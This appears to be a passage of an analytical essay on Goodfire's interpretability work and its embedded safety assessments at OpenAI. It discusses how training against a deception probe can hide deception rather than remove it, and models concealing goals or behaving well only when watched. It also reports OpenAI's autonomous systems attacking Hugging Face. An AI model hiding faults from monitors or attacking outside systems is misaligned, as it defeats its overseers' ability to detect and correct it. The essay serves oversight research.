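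Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, gives another reason in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. Researchers at AI developers mostly study their own company's models, while Goodfire works on models of DNA, images, video and language. Ho thinks that comparing these different kinds of model teaches the company more about neural networks in general. Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions about what the scientific work will yield.

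### Money and staff

Much of Goodfire's money has gone into hiring. Ho's list of colleagues includes McGrath, who founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind; Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the field's founding papers at OpenAI; and Lee Sharkey, who led a group that pioneered SAEs for language models at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

These people were already working on interpretability, some of them at organisations concerned with safety. By hiring them, Goodfire mostly moved expertise from one employer to another. The field gains more clearly from recruits who worked outside it, such as Owen Lewis, who worked on coding agents at Google. Ho says several senior scientists have also joined from other fields.

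Investors backed a company with two lines of business, so it is also hard to attribute their money to its scientific work. Even specialists were unsure what the investors expected to earn from it. In a comment on his post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative, but he also thought some investors might be making speculative bets on an exciting field.

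### Tools for language models

If the scientific work had improved tools for auditing language models, Goodfire's own work on such models should show the improvement. Its open SAEs for Llama can't show this, because Goodfire published its research on them in 2024, before its work on Evo 2. They were useful to safety researchers mainly because anyone could run them. The AuditBench team did so and found that the SAEs gave investigators little help.

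Goodfire later trained SAEs on DeepSeek's R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in February 2026 it described how to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. Auditors of the strongest language models need tools that work at this scale. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so the need for tools that handle larger models probably came from language models.

The work closest to an audit concerns Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, its training recipes and versions of the model saved during training. One training stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This stage made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

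Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. It then changed the training and measured whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains. Because Olmo's whole training process is reproducible, Goodfire could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official versions.

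The method, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, is meant to predict how preference training will change a model before the full training run. It also revealed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to look for. The subject is silly, but auditors also have to find faults that nobody has anticipated.

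An auditor could learn more from this project than from another match with Swiss-Prot, because the training pairs and retrained models provide ground truth about where a behaviour came from. The project still leaves out the hardest part of an audit. Olmo complied openly with harmful requests, so a standard test could detect the problem, and nothing suggests that Olmo was hiding a goal. Goodfire also had access to all the training data, and such access was enough to solve Anthropic's 2025 game without SAEs. Ai2 mentions no contribution from biological models in its account of the project.

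### The claim about single neurons

In autumn 2026 Cammarata published a post arguing that researchers have misread the neurons in neural networks. Neurons often respond to things that seem unrelated, which is one of the main reasons for using SAEs. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata returned to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model in which one neuron responds to both cars and cats. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

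If many neurons in language models also each have one describable function, auditors could read them directly, without first training an SAE, whose features change from one training run to the next. But one neuron in an image model is very little evidence for that. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks that researchers can explain less than one part in 10,000 of what happens inside the best models, and that the post misleads the public about how far the field has come. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

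Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This is a serious gap for auditors, because a model could represent a hidden objective through a combination of neurons that each have an innocent and accurate description. Goodfire's later measurements on language models, which the post by testingthewaters questioned, are evidence about how readable single neurons are on ordinary text. They do not show whether an auditor who reads neurons finds more planted faults than one who only talks to the model.

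### A record of reliability

Commercial work could also help auditors by testing the same methods again and again in front of customers who notice errors.

The record so far is mixed. Fragment length passed a test on 25 new people, but the replication of the evolutionary tree in Evo 2 found a much weaker effect, and the prophage feature was unreliable across bacterial genomes. Outsiders found both problems because Evo 2 is open. A company has little commercial reason to publish its failures, but an auditor needs to know about them to estimate a method's sensitivity.

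McGrath prefers to judge progress in interpretability by whether its tools can make training produce the results developers want, rather than by success in biology. He finds most proposed benchmarks unconvincing. Goodfire's early example is a language model it trained to make half as many false statements. That test bears more directly on safety than a match with a protein database, but a method that corrects a known fault may still be unable to find one that developers don't know about.

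### What OpenAI wanted from Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during this period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in that headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

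The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not enter the talks for the biology work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held them while investigating its own models' behaviour, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That research began with an image model and is now moving to language models.

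Commercial scientific work may still have helped safety indirectly. Nanda counted only about five potential customers among the leading developers, and a company that depended on them would find it hard to refuse an offer from one. Income from hospitals and research institutes could make refusal easier. It is unknown whether it did so for Goodfire, because the company's scientific income is not public and its investors' money would have had the same effect.

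### The embedded assessments

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. Altman had made a similar promise on September 12, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
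|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | A model's internals, in order to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |

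Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform. OpenAI says assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Outside auditors have lacked this kind of access, and of the four possible benefits, Goodfire has most clearly obtained this one. But OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

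The terms for publication also differ. According to OpenAI, Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses. Apollo has promised two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

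Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit accepts no payment. OpenAI pays for computing, approves the staff and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. If Goodfire published only selected lessons, readers would know much less about what it had been unable to examine.

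*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. When the finding is about misalignment, the delay also means the public may first hear of the fault after the developer has changed the model, when outsiders can no longer check the original.

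Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that conversations with employees show outside researchers what they have missed.

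OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, too, says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. The restriction on conversations may matter less for interpretability than for other methods, because Goodfire can analyse activations without interviewing anyone. Still, the engineers who trained a model are often best able to say whether a strange feature reflects a fault or a known quirk of the data.

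### What paying customers can check

Commercial science could also draw effort away from safety. Prima Mente can find out whether a biomarker separates patients from healthy people, but a developer who receives a clean audit report cannot easily tell whether its model is sound or the auditor missed something. Customers will therefore find discoveries easier to judge and pay for than audits for concealed goals. Language-model customers have the same bias towards results they can check, such as whether a model's statements match the facts.

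Goodfire's public record gives this worry some support. A commenter in TheManxLoiner's thread had seen no project with a real customer that involved training on interpretability, and Nanda noted that several of the clients Goodfire had discussed publicly were for science. But the company also does work with no obvious scientific buyer. In August 2025 it published a method for discovering rare undesired behaviours by comparing two versions of a model, and in June 2026 it published one for detecting when a model recognises a test. Goodfire's *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* describes the company's mission as solving the technical alignment problem. Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh such a mission against profit but does not guarantee any particular amount of safety work.

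AI developers are both investors and clients, which creates a different conflict of interest. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, and Ho believes this was Anthropic's first investment in another company. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire therefore has commercial reasons to keep both companies happy when it assesses models. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may help.

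In February, McGrath thought the leading developers were highly unlikely to become Goodfire's main customers. He called them "terrible customers" because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any deal large enough to matter would give the developer a strong incentive to copy the technique and stop paying Goodfire. Nanda made a similar argument and doubted that a developer would pay more than about $25 million for such research, although he raised the possibility of an acquisition to hire the staff.

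A critic in the same thread answered that such companies usually come to work for the leading developers by being bought. Nine months later, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire. Goodfire's refusal, if the report is right, is evidence in its favour, but the agreement that followed still made a leading developer an important partner. McGrath had declined to rule out such customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools that he considered almost certainly harmless.

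The critic also doubted that Goodfire would respond well to evidence of risk, because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath agreed that the concern was fair and said Goodfire had removed such terms from its default paperwork. This matters to outsiders because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published method failed elsewhere.

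### Training on the signals that auditors need

The sharpest dispute about Goodfire concerns its plan to use interpretability during training. Suppose that a probe detects deception, and that a developer adds the probe's score to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{task}(\theta) + \lambda\, p(h_\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, h_θ for its activations, p for the probe's score and λ for the score's weight. Training can reduce the total by moving the deception to a direction in the activations that the probe does not measure, instead of removing it. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026) calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' name for training against the tools they need for oversight.

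McGrath agrees that naive versions fail in this way. Goodfire's project on false statements did two things differently. It used the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, and it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change. In simplified form, the reward for an answer y is

$$r(y) = r_{task}(y) - \lambda\, p(h_0(y))$$

where h₀(y) are the frozen copy's activations as it reads the answer. The model in training cannot lower the penalty by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never reads them. It has to write a different answer. McGrath reports that the method held up through billions of tokens (short pieces of text) of training, and that the probe could afterwards still detect false statements in the activations of the trained model itself.

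This result shows that a probe can keep working despite some training against it, but false statements are easier to detect than hidden objectives. A false statement appears in the answer, so it can affect the frozen copy's activations. A model with a hidden objective may write normal answers, and the frozen copy does not contain a goal that the trained model acquired later. To look for that goal, an auditor would have to read the trained model's own activations.

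Goodfire's longer-term plan is to control what a model learns from each example. Suppose a model trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. It will improve at mathematics and also start to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire scores each SAE feature i by

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\; d_i \cdot g_t$$

where T is the length of the text, f_i(t) is the feature's strength at position t, d_i is its direction, and g_t is the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activations there would change the training loss. Features with large scores are those that the example would affect most. A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate.

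Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work for long, because the model learns another way to produce the same style. McGrath says other algorithms avoid the problem by not working against what the training data rewards. One reply to Benson's post argues that this would solve the problem only if researchers could correctly interpret every component of the gradient. Otherwise, training would change the parts that nobody understands. This is a fair objection, because SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained and often have misleading labels, but the reply includes no measurements of how much damage this does.

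Nanda thinks researchers should study what happens when developers train a model using probes of its internals. He argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that they might learn things from a model's internals that they cannot learn from its behaviour, such as whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. He expects a fixed probe to do less harm than one retrained every hundred steps, since repeated retraining rewards the model for becoming hard to probe. He also questions how much this training would put at risk, because he does not yet trust any lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in release audits as experimental.

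A commenter on Nanda's post objected that developers will assume a useful technique is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. If training against a detector made bad behaviour disappear, a developer without a separate detector could not tell whether the training had removed the behaviour or hidden it. Nanda replied that such harm would be easy to demonstrate and that he would probably assign somebody to do it. That would work for published techniques, but not for one a company uses privately on a closed model.

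McGrath proposes training with some tools and testing with others. Tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, could guide training, while activation oracles and interpretability agents, which can take much longer, would examine the finished model. He calls every solution hypothetical so far and says he would endorse the techniques for a risky frontier training run only if researchers found a strong solution to this problem. He also says this approach is limited because many successful tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that defeats one may defeat others.

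The problem can arise even if nobody puts a probe's score into the training formula. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to correct their models, and they may repeat the process until the tool finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each correction has a 30% chance of removing a fault and a 10% chance of merely hiding it from the tool. In the remaining 60% of cases the fault stays visible and the researchers try again. Once the tool finds nothing, the chance that the fault is still there is

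$$\frac{0.10}{0.30 + 0.10} = 25\%$$

If a second tool, not used in the corrections, caught 60% of the hidden faults, this figure would fall from 25% to about 12% among the models that passed both. If the second tool missed the same faults as the first, the figure would stay at 25%. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work combines monitoring and debugging and mentions no tool held back for a final test.
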